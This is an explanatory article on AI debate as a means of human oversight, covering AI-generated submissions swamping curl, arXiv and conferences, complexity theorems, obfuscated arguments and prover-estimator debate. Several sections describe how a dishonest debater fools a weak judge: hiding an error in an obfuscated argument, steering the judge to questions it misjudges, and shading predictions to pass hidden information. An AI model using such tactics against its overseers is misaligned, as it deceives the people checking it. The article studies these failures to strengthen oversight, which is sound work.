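27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can check this in a minute, and it would refute any argument for the conjecture, however long. But the two mathematicians needed a computer search to find it, so a refutation can be hard to find even when it is easy to show.

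An argument is easiest to refute when its conclusion depends on every step. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%, and an opponent needs to expose just one bad step. The galloper's 20 claims are harder to refute because each supports the conclusion separately. A speaker who wants to avoid being refuted will therefore prefer many separate claims to one long chain, unless the chain is so long that nobody can find the bad step (the problem of obfuscated arguments).

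### Submissions that outran their reviewers

Scientific journals and software projects face the debater's problem on a larger scale. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines *verification pressure* as the rate at which claims arrive, multiplied by the effort needed to check each one and divided by the capacity for checking. When the pressure exceeds one, reviewers can check only some of what they receive. In the ten-minute debate, 20 claims that each take 2.5 minutes to check produce a pressure of 20 × 2.5 ÷ 10, or 5. AI raises the pressure by making submissions easier to write.

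One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its *bug bounty* paid people who reported security flaws. According to the project's 2025 figures, relayed in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), AI-generated reports made up about 20% of submissions, and only about 5% of all reports were valid, so the maintainers read about 20 reports for each real vulnerability. In slides for a talk, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, put the share of AI "slop" at 30–70% but noted that the exact rate was hard to assess.

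Stenberg first tried simpler remedies, according to the open-source news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

ArXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has had similar trouble. Its volunteer moderators used to reject hopeless papers at a glance. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh (2025) that in an experiment with his son, a chatbot took under five minutes to produce a professional-looking paper on a new theory of the universe. Neither of them supplied any technical content. Ginsparg said the fault in papers like this is invisible "until you actually tried to follow the logic". The site received a record 26,000 submissions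 in September 2025.

The next month, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to the statement 404 Media quoted, and language models had made them easy to churn out. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tested the reasoning behind the rule. They estimated that AI had written 28% of computer science review papers in 2025 and 19% of other papers. But the other papers are far more numerous, so AI-written research papers have outnumbered AI-written reviews almost six to one since 2023. The rule therefore does not apply to most AI-written papers. It may still save moderators' time if reviews are the papers least worth reading, which Elazar and Antoniak did not measure.

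In 2026 arXiv added a one-year ban for authors whose papers clearly showed they hadn't checked their AI's output, for instance by citing papers that don't exist. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, wrote that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper", as 404 Media reported. This is the same inference as with the 20 claims, but here one error is enough because a careful author almost never cites an invented paper. Even so, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the growing number of papers held back for a closer look was putting "a major strain" on staff and moderators.

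Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, also rose quickly, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Much of that increase reflects growth in the field. But for its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write the text themselves, arguing that submitting AI text "externalises the cost of verifying that work". The organisers rejected 178 of 969 submissions without review and, for another 123, asked authors to prove their own involvement, for example with earlier drafts. This moves some of the work of verification back to the people who produce the papers. The organisers relied mainly on an AI detector, so these figures count papers flagged as machine-written, not papers found to be false.

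Reviewers at ICLR, another large AI conference, have missed fabricated citations that they could have looked up. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning* cites an examination of 300 submissions to the 2026 meeting, at least 50 of which contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Some of those reviewers may not have read the papers at all. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that a detection company classified 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated.

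Journals using the ScholarOne submission system also received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026). Reviewers were already becoming harder to recruit. Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites data from one large submission system, where people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

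Achim's own contribution is a mathematical model of why easier writing might leave a field with less verified knowledge. Editors can't see directly how good a paper is, so they judge it partly by how ambitious it looks. This works while weak researchers find ambitious papers hard to imitate. As imitation gets easier, editors have to demand more ambitious work to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and such work takes longer to review. Past a certain point, verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink, even if editors make the best possible decisions. Reviewers may then volunteer less time because their work achieves less. In the model, easier writing would do no harm if editors could see quality directly. Better tools for checking would also reduce the problem.

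### Has AI made refutation cheaper as well?

Curl's situation reversed within weeks. The project returned to HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, in March 2026. By late April, slop was no longer a problem, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all were written with AI, yet 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at or above the rate before AI. Closing the bounty may have discouraged people only after money, but better tools seem to have helped too.

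AI now often supplies a *reproducer*, a short program or set of steps that triggers the reported bug. Writing one used to be a difficult part of reporting a bug, but Stenberg, the lead developer, says in *ignore the slop* that it now takes "just a prompt or two". Maintainers can run the reproducer to see whether the bug is real, which is easier than following hundreds of lines of explanation.

The maintainers still ended up with more work. Reports soon came in at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. Large numbers of true claims can overwhelm reviewers just as false ones can, and true claims are harder to turn away.

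AI also finds errors in what people have written. Over eight to ten months, AI scanning tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl. But people still have to check the findings. When someone scanned the code with Anthropic's Mythos model, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team spent hours working out that only one was real. In another AI scan, 36 of 45 findings were ordinary bugs, five were vulnerabilities, and only one was completely wrong (Stenberg, 2026). The tool was good at finding faults but much worse at judging how serious they were.

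Software can look for fabricated references in bulk, so reviewers no longer have to look up each one by hand. The Next Web describes an audit of 126 million references that found fake ones in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, a roughly tenfold increase. It is harder to find out whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

The ratio of the effort needed to refute a claim to the effort needed to make it matters most in a timed debate, where both sides have equal time. Elsewhere, it matters more whether anyone can afford to check the claim at all. In the example from Huang and colleagues, checking an article cost 13 times as much as writing it, but only 18 cents, which would buy about half a minute of a person's time at $20 an hour. AI could therefore make refutation much more affordable even if the ratio stayed as bad as Brandolini said. It would help less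 with some of the fabrications they found, which attributed claims to real institutions. The checking agent could not settle these without consulting experts or seeing unpublished data.

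## Can two opposing speakers lead a weak judge to the truth in theory?

In theory, two opposing speakers can lead a weak judge to the truth. A judge who has time to check only one step of a long argument can reach the right verdict if an opponent knows where the argument goes wrong and points to that step. Computer scientists have proved several theorems of this kind since 2018. The theorems assume that the judge gets the last small step right, and several also assume that the speakers have far more computing power than any real person or machine.

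### A disputed sum

Suppose Alice claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,300. The true total is 51,200, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can look at the list but has time for only a few additions.

The judge asks Alice for the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512. Her two answers must add up to 51,300, or she loses at once. But the true sums add up to 51,200, so at least one of her answers must be false. Say she gives 25,700 for the first half, which is correct, and 25,600 for the second half, which is actually 25,500. Bob points to the second half. Alice must now split it into two groups of 256 and give a sum for each, and again at least one of her answers has to be false.

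Each round halves the disputed group. After ten rounds only one number is in dispute, and Alice is claiming, for example, that the 700th number on the list is 143 when it is 43. The judge looks at that number and rules for Bob.

If Alice's total had been right, she could have answered truthfully at every step, and whichever halves Bob picked, he would have ended at a number she had stated correctly. So the honest speaker wins in either role.

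The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A list of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds. Without Bob, the judge would have to guess which half to check in each round. If only one half contained Alice's falsehood each time, all ten guesses would be right only once in 1,024 attempts.

This is a simpler version of an example from Irving and colleagues, where the speakers dispute how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Irving and colleagues also compare debate to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, because that depends on a vast tree of possible replies. But if two professionals play the game out, the amateur can count the score at the end. The game follows only one path through the tree, but both players chose their moves to win, so the result is evidence about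 the rest of the tree.

### What can one speaker prove, and what can two?

Complexity theorists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. They treat a problem as feasible if it can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that a judge limited to polynomial time can solve alone.

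If one speaker hands the judge a written argument, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as Sudoku. Other claims have no evidence short enough for the judge to check. For example, a written proof that a player can force a win from some position in Go might have to cover every possible line of play.

Adding an opponent solves this problem, because Bob will choose the reply he thinks is strongest and Alice has to answer only that one. Irving and colleagues showed that each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, as well as counting collections too large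 to list. In the sum debate, 300 rounds would be enough for a list of 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

One speaker can achieve more than NP if the judge can ask questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted speaker can convince a questioning judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Shamir's method doesn't need Bob, but Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that it requires an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. It fails if some steps depend on human judgement, which nobody can write as a formula. The theorem about two speakers still holds in that case, and this is the main theoretical reason for having an opponent.

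Speakers can also exploit ambiguous wording. Suppose Alice claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three of them lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they count 5 twice.

Researchers added a rule called *cross-examination* in 2020 to deal with this trick. Bob may question copies of Alice that don't know which half he will dispute, and ask them which half the 5 belongs to. If the copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. If they all give the same answer, he disputes the half that this answer makes false. This would be hard to arrange with people, but with a language model it only takes running a second copy or deleting the later messages from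 the text the model reads.

According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), cross-examination extends the power of debate to NEXP, a class containing problems whose evidence may be exponentially long. One debater, Alice, can in effect commit to a document too long for anyone to write down, because her opponent, Bob, can ask separate copies of her about any line and expose any inconsistency.

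Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, since no real system could solve every problem in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues add that debate depends on the speakers being equally able and having the right incentives, and on one of them being truthful.

The 2018 paper also reported a small experiment. A program acting as judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest program could beat all nine false digits on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The experiment tested debate before a judge who had less information than the debaters, rather than less ability.

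### Honest speakers with limited computing power

In the 2018 theorem, an honest speaker may need an exponential amount of computing to work out which half of a claim is false. Real speakers can't do that much computing, so the theorem doesn't show that honesty would win in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed *doubly-efficient debate*, which keeps the work manageable for both the honest speaker and the judge.

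It applies to tasks made up of T steps, each of which a person could judge. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and writes instructions for reviewing the evidence: find the studies, discard any with clear flaws, and combine the results of the rest. Alice follows the instructions and writes down every step. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

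If Alice has cheated, Bob can find out where by doing the task himself and comparing his record with hers. The first line on which they differ is her error. This works even if Alice has unlimited computing power, because more computing cannot make a wrong step correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for a task of T steps, the honest speaker needs on the order of T log T steps of work, and the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. For a task of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest speaker needs on the order of 20 million steps, and the human can still settle the dispute by judging a single step.

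This is the closest the theory comes to proving that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. It also covers cases where Alice comes up with the plan herself, provided people could check her whole justification if they had enough time.

The basic version assumes that a human judgement always comes out the same way, but reviewers often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. In a second version, Alice predicts what share of people would say the study has a clear flaw, for example three-quarters. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her prediction. This version works only for tasks where small shifts in people's opinions can't add up to a large change in the final answer.

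It also shows how large a "constant" number of judgements can be. Suppose shifting people's answers by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point. The published protocol would then need 192 × 150² × ln 100 opinions on the disputed step, or roughly 20 million. Proofs of this kind are seldom optimized for small constants, so a practical version might need far fewer. But the theorem guarantees only that the number won't grow as the task gets longer.

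*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that if predictions are allowed to be slightly off, Alice can shade each one a little up or down without risking defeat. Over many steps, the pattern can convey information about something the judge never asked about. A speaker with several true arguments to choose from can similarly pick the one that leaves the impression it wants. So a debate can end in the right verdict and still mislead the judge about other things. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent watch for shading that persists over many rounds, which limits this particular trick.

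A more basic objection is that T may be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the same research, points out that an AI system may have learned shortcuts that reach an answer in a few steps that no person can judge. Somebody could perhaps spell out those steps in a form people can follow, but the result might be as long as all of the system's training data. Spelling out only the parts that Bob disputes doesn't work against an obfuscated argument, because Bob can't tell which part to dispute.

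### How little does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to be sure of reaching the right verdict. For essentially every problem that debate can settle efficiently, this number is on the order of log n, where n is the length of the input in bits. They put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

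The method resembles doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, where each operation combines two bits into one. Bob gives the number of one operation he says is wrong. If there are a million operations, that number is 20 bits long. The judge reads the number, then the disputed operation's result and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

For harder problems, the speakers first hold an ordinary debate, which the judge does not decide. Alice then writes out, operation by operation, the procedure the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The number of bits the judge must read depends on the length of this procedure. If it takes n³ operations, the formula gives about 63 bits for a million-bit input, which is three times the headline figure but still very few.

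A judge can't manage with many fewer than 20 bits. Each bit has two possible values, so reading 20 bits can direct the judge to at most about a million places in the input. Reading 15 could direct the judge to only about 33,000, so most of the input could never affect the verdict. Choosing at random which bits to read lowers the number needed by at most about three.

The theorem again assumes speakers with unlimited computing power. Also, misreading just one of those 23 bits can be enough to make the judge pick the wrong side.

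### Judges who keep making the same mistake

Suppose the judge of the disputed sum reads 1,023 of the numbers correctly but always misreads the 700th, reading 43 as 143. This judge is right about 99.9% of the list. But if Alice knows about the mistake, she can put the entire error in her claimed sum at that number. Even if Bob makes no mistakes, he will lead the judge to the 700th number, and the judge will rule for Alice every time.

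Asking more people helps only if their mistakes differ. If most people misread the number in the same way, a majority vote will confirm the error. The version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for disagreement doesn't help either, because it treats whatever most people say as correct. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge is reliably wrong about some questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still lists protection against systematic human error among the things researchers need to find.

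The digit experiment shows how a debater can seek out such weaknesses. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were fairly scattered. When a liar chose half of the pixels, the judge was right more often, but its remaining errors were the ones the liar could exploit. The successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. They argue that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social side of the judgements that training depends on. Experiments are needed to measure how often real judges make such mistakes, but in theory even a low average error rate isn't reassuring, because a speaker who can choose which question the judge ends up answering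 will choose one that the judge gets wrong.

### Can a debate survive the judge's errors?

Irving and colleagues suggested improving judgments by taking a majority vote, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, or limiting debate to subjects that people are good at judging. They thought debate would work if judges were above some threshold of ability, but they didn't know whether people were above it.

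Another approach is to include the judge's errors in the theorem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) does this for a person questioning a single AI model. Its guarantees depend on two error rates the user must supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person makes a mistake carrying out a check. This makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to show that the rates are right. An error rate measured on ordinary claims may be far too low for claims the model has chosen because people misjudge them.

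A third reply is to accept only arguments whose conclusions would hold even if a few judgements were wrong. Chen and colleagues call a computation *robust* if changing a small fraction of the human answers wouldn't change the result. They consider this a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being right is unreliable. They show that a judge can check a single speaker's robust computation by sampling, without an opponent.

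Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, apply a similar idea to two speakers. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17. Checking one of her 66 papers at random has about a one in four chance of exposing her, and checking ten has about a 95% chance. If she had said that only 50 papers support the claim, misreporting a single paper could change the conclusion, and her opponent, Bob, would have to check all 50. Under the rule Li and colleagues propose, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile.

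Their proof assumes that the judge is right about each paper, but the same requirement limits the damage if the judge isn't. Suppose the judge is always wrong about five of the 99 papers. Those mistakes can conceal at most five of a lying Alice's 17 falsehoods, so a random draw still goes against her at least 12 times in 66, or 18% of the time. An honest Alice, with 66 papers that support the claim, would lose a draw at most five times in 66, or 8%. After enough draws, the judge could tell which Alice was speaking. In the disputed sum, by contrast, one misread number was enough to defeat the honest side completely.

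The drawback is that many true claims have no robust argument. A mathematical proof fails if any step fails. Contracts are similar, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Li and colleagues also proved that the work of checking fragile arguments is unavoidable as long as the only way to find out how a person would judge something is to ask them. A better debate rule can't avoid that work unless it uses some information about how people reach their judgements.

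Bob could also have a veto that lets him overrule the judge on, say, 1% of questions without giving a reason. Alice would win only if her argument survived his changes. This protects the verdict from the judge's errors, wherever they are, as long as they make up no more than 1% of questions. However, that share depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but speakers trained to win might steer debates towards questions that nobody normally asks, and people might get most of those wrong.

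### Will training find the honest strategy?

These theorems show that an honest speaker can win. Developers who train AI systems through debate also need the systems to learn how to win honestly, using only the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this separate problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Their speakers don't know in advance how the judge decides. For each in a series of questions, they propose an answer, debate it and learn from the verdict.

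A few wrong verdicts can lead to many wrong answers in this setting. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which the best learner gives at most d wrong answers if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner gives on the order of d × k wrong answers. If d is 20, five wrong verdicts could lead to roughly 100 wrong answers. In ordinary learning, where a teacher states the correct answer each time, a learner can limit the effect of five wrong labels to about five extra mistakes in the long run. These problems are worst cases built for a proof, and training on real questions may go better.

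Lechner and colleagues also found problems on which competing speakers never learn the right answers, while cooperating speakers learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating opponent still raises objections, but chooses the ones that will help the judge reach the correct conclusion, which an opponent who only wants to win has no reason to do.

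## Can a false argument hide its error from everyone?

A speaker can build a false argument whose error nobody can find, not even an opponent who knows that the conclusion is wrong. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI encountered these *obfuscated arguments* in 2019 and 2020, when they had people debate physics problems. Doubly-efficient debate avoids them, but only if the full argument is short enough to write out. Theorists have since designed rules that let Bob win without finding the error, although those rules also reject many true arguments.

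### Debates about melting ice

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the set-up. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means available. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. One of them asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

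The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They chose this demanding target so that honesty would need an obvious advantage, not one that only a statistical test could detect.

The early debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation away from the weak part of the case. So the team required debaters to support each claim with a few smaller claims, and the next round dealt with only one of these, until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to settle. Cross-examination stopped debaters from changing what their words meant halfway through. Ideally, a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate would have answered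 the questions, but people can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only that earlier part answered them.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the dishonest debaters still had a way to win, because they could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, but no win rates, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the errors. The experiments are therefore good evidence that skilled people can build such arguments, but only weak evidence about how often the arguments would succeed.

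### Why honest and dishonest arguments looked alike

Suppose Alice is debating Bob and has to defend a false conclusion, F. She argues that some claim A is true and that F follows from it, but neither of them knows whether A is true. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that one of her two steps is wrong. The error is in asserting A if A is false, and in inferring F from A if A is true, so Bob can't say which step is wrong without finding out whether A is true.

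If Alice supports each of the two steps with two more claims that nobody can settle, the error could be in any of four places, and another layer makes it eight. After ten layers the argument has 1,024 small steps, and any given one is very likely to be right. In the disputed sum, Bob could add up each half of the list to see which total was false, but he has no similar way to check which half of this argument contains the error.

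The judge sees a long, complicated argument. Alice says it probably contains no mistakes, and Bob says it probably contains one but admits he doesn't know where. An honest Alice with a true conclusion could face the same complaint from a dishonest Bob. If the judge checks a step, it will always be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that might reveal an obfuscated argument. They considered whether the argument departs from the reasoning that led the speaker to the answer, but honest experts also have to construct new arguments, because they use shortcuts and intuitions that a lay judge would not accept. Length is no better as a sign, since some of the honest arguments they wrote out for comparison already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument finished.

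A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano thought this was the obvious next step, but they worried that the evidence would be hard to present. An expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one way of setting up a problem is messy and another is clean, but that is difficult to prove to someone who hasn't solved any.

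### A number with hidden factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but a computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors.

In a hypothetical debate about whether RSA-2048 can be divided into smaller factors, Bob, who is honest, says that it can. He gives the result of a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says that it can't, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that she is wrong, but he doesn't know which of her two claims is false.

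The example needs a small repair. One of the two primes is below the number's square root and the other is above it, so Bob could always name one of Alice's false claims. But Alice only needs to rule out factors below the square root, because RSA-2048 must have one there if it has any. She can claim that there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root. Bob then can't reliably tell which claim is false. If he could, he could keep halving the range and find the factor in about a thousand rounds, and nobody knows how to do that.

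If Bob guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a tiny range with no factor in it, and the judge will rule for Alice. She can also copy Bob's complaint and say that his proof of the test must contain a mistake, although she can't tell where.

Barnes and Christiano think this case is too easy, and that a real debate would still reach the right answer. Bob could explain that a mistake in a proof like his would be fairly easy to find, so Alice's failure to point to one is evidence that there isn't one. Factoring a huge number is known to be hard, so Bob's failure to find the factors is no evidence about whether Alice is right. A judge who understood this difference could disallow arguments like hers. In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments didn't differ so obviously.

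*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to demonstrate the difference. He asks Alice questions that resemble her subclaims, constructed so that he knows the answers. In the factoring debate, for example, he could privately multiply two large primes and ask her which range contains the smaller one. If she can't say, she isn't justified in claiming to know that her own ranges are empty. This works only for some kinds of problem, because Bob needs a way to produce similar questions with known answers.

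### The odds of finding one bad step

If an argument has n steps, f of them are flawed, and a judge checks k steps at random, the chance of finding at least one flaw is about

1 − (1 − f/n)^k

The table applies this to an argument of 1,000 steps and a judge who checks 20 of them. The last column is for a judge who had no idea at first whether the argument was sound or had the stated number of flaws, and who then found nothing wrong in the 20 checks.

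| Flaws in 1,000 steps | Chance that 20 checks find one | Confidence that the argument is sound after 20 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 55% |
| 100 | 88% | 89% |

A judge who finds no error in 20 steps has learned almost nothing about whether the argument contains a single flaw, and would have to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding it. If there are 100 flaws, the judge will usually find one within 20 checks. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

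The same arithmetic applies to honest arguments. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 0.99³⁰, or 74%, sure that all of them are right. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge would need to be 99.6% sure of each step. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the debaters' probabilities for a final step were never further apart than 96% and nearly 100%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

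### What can a judge learn from speakers with limited computing power?

The results about PSPACE and NEXP assume that the speakers have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the speakers are limited to a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called *MA*.

MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin hands Arthur a written argument, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. MA is like NP except that Arthur may make random choices, such as which parts to sample, and may accept a small chance of error. Merlin has no opponent, so the result means that a judge can trust only what the speakers themselves could write out and verify. Speakers who can do that don't need an elaborate debate, because both could write down their whole case and a program trained to imitate a human checker could go through every step.

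That would still be useful, because a machine could write and check arguments far longer than anyone could read. But it excludes a lot of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write an argument, in a reasonable time, that would make a layperson equally confident. Experts use more compact concepts than laypeople do, and may trust them because of long experience, without being able to derive them from anything simpler.

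In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of an AI system that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked on all its training data. The judge would have to go through the data to check that claim. Lechner and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage over people will come more from such learned facts than from raw computing power. If so, debate will have trouble with much of the knowledge that makes these systems worth consulting.

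### A proof that stood for eleven years

An error can stay hidden without anyone trying to hide it. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found the mistake.

Kempe's method starts with a map on which one country is still uncoloured, and frees a colour for it by swapping two colours along a chain of connected countries. In one case the method needs two such swaps. Each is harmless by itself, but making both can leave two neighbours with the same colour, and Heawood drew a map on which this happens.

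In some ways this was a milder problem than an obfuscated argument. Kempe's conclusion was true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer's help in 1976, and the mistake in his proof was easy to demonstrate once Heawood had found it. But because the conclusion was true, nobody could have inferred from it that the proof contained a mistake. The case still suggests that a judge should conclude little from an opponent's silence, since mathematicians had eleven years to object to a published proof of a famous problem, much longer than any debate would last.

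### An opponent who only has to estimate

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob no longer has to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the rules. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false, and Bob gives a probability that it is true. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
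2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A fixed rule works out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the main claim. If the result differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
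5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise from round to round. Suppose Bob says that a claim is 90% likely and Alice says this is too high. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, she gains 0.3 times the stake for that round. If they imply 95%, she loses 0.05 times the stake.

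Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a 1,000-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. She presents ten subclaims that cover 100 steps each. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. So he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. He can consistently be nearly sure of each subclaim and certain that they aren't all true.

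Alice picks a subclaim and divides it into ten parts, and Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being true. After one more round, the parts are single steps, and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance. If Alice says this is too low, she will be right 999 times in 1,000, gaining 0.001 of the stake each time, and wrong once, losing 0.999 of it. Her average gain is zero, and she would do no better by saying the estimate was too high.

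In earlier kinds of debate, Bob had to choose which part of the argument to attack. Now Alice has to say where Bob's estimate is wrong, and she doesn't know where the error is either. Similarly, a software reviewer may not be able to find a bug in a huge, tangled program, but can still say that it probably contains one and ask for more tests.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do something like this against any strategy Alice might use. They start with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. They then find a way Alice could tell his estimates from the truth, change the estimates so that it no longer works, and repeat. After a limited number of corrections, Alice can no longer gain on average from the final estimates.

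However, the size of Bob's strategy grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims Alice presents at once. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the "comparable effort" claim holds only when she presents very few. Each correction in the proof also uses the true answers, which Bob doesn't have. The theorem shows that good estimates exist, but he would have to learn them in training.

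### The true arguments it rejects

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose all 1,000 of her steps are right. Bob says that exactly one is wrong and gives the same estimates as before. Alice says in the last round that 99.9% is too low, and she gains 0.001 of the stake every time, whereas a liar would have averaged zero. Honesty gives her an advantage, but it is so small that the judge would need on the order of a thousand debates to notice it, and by then could have checked every step.

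The rules therefore work well only for arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, in a ρ-stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

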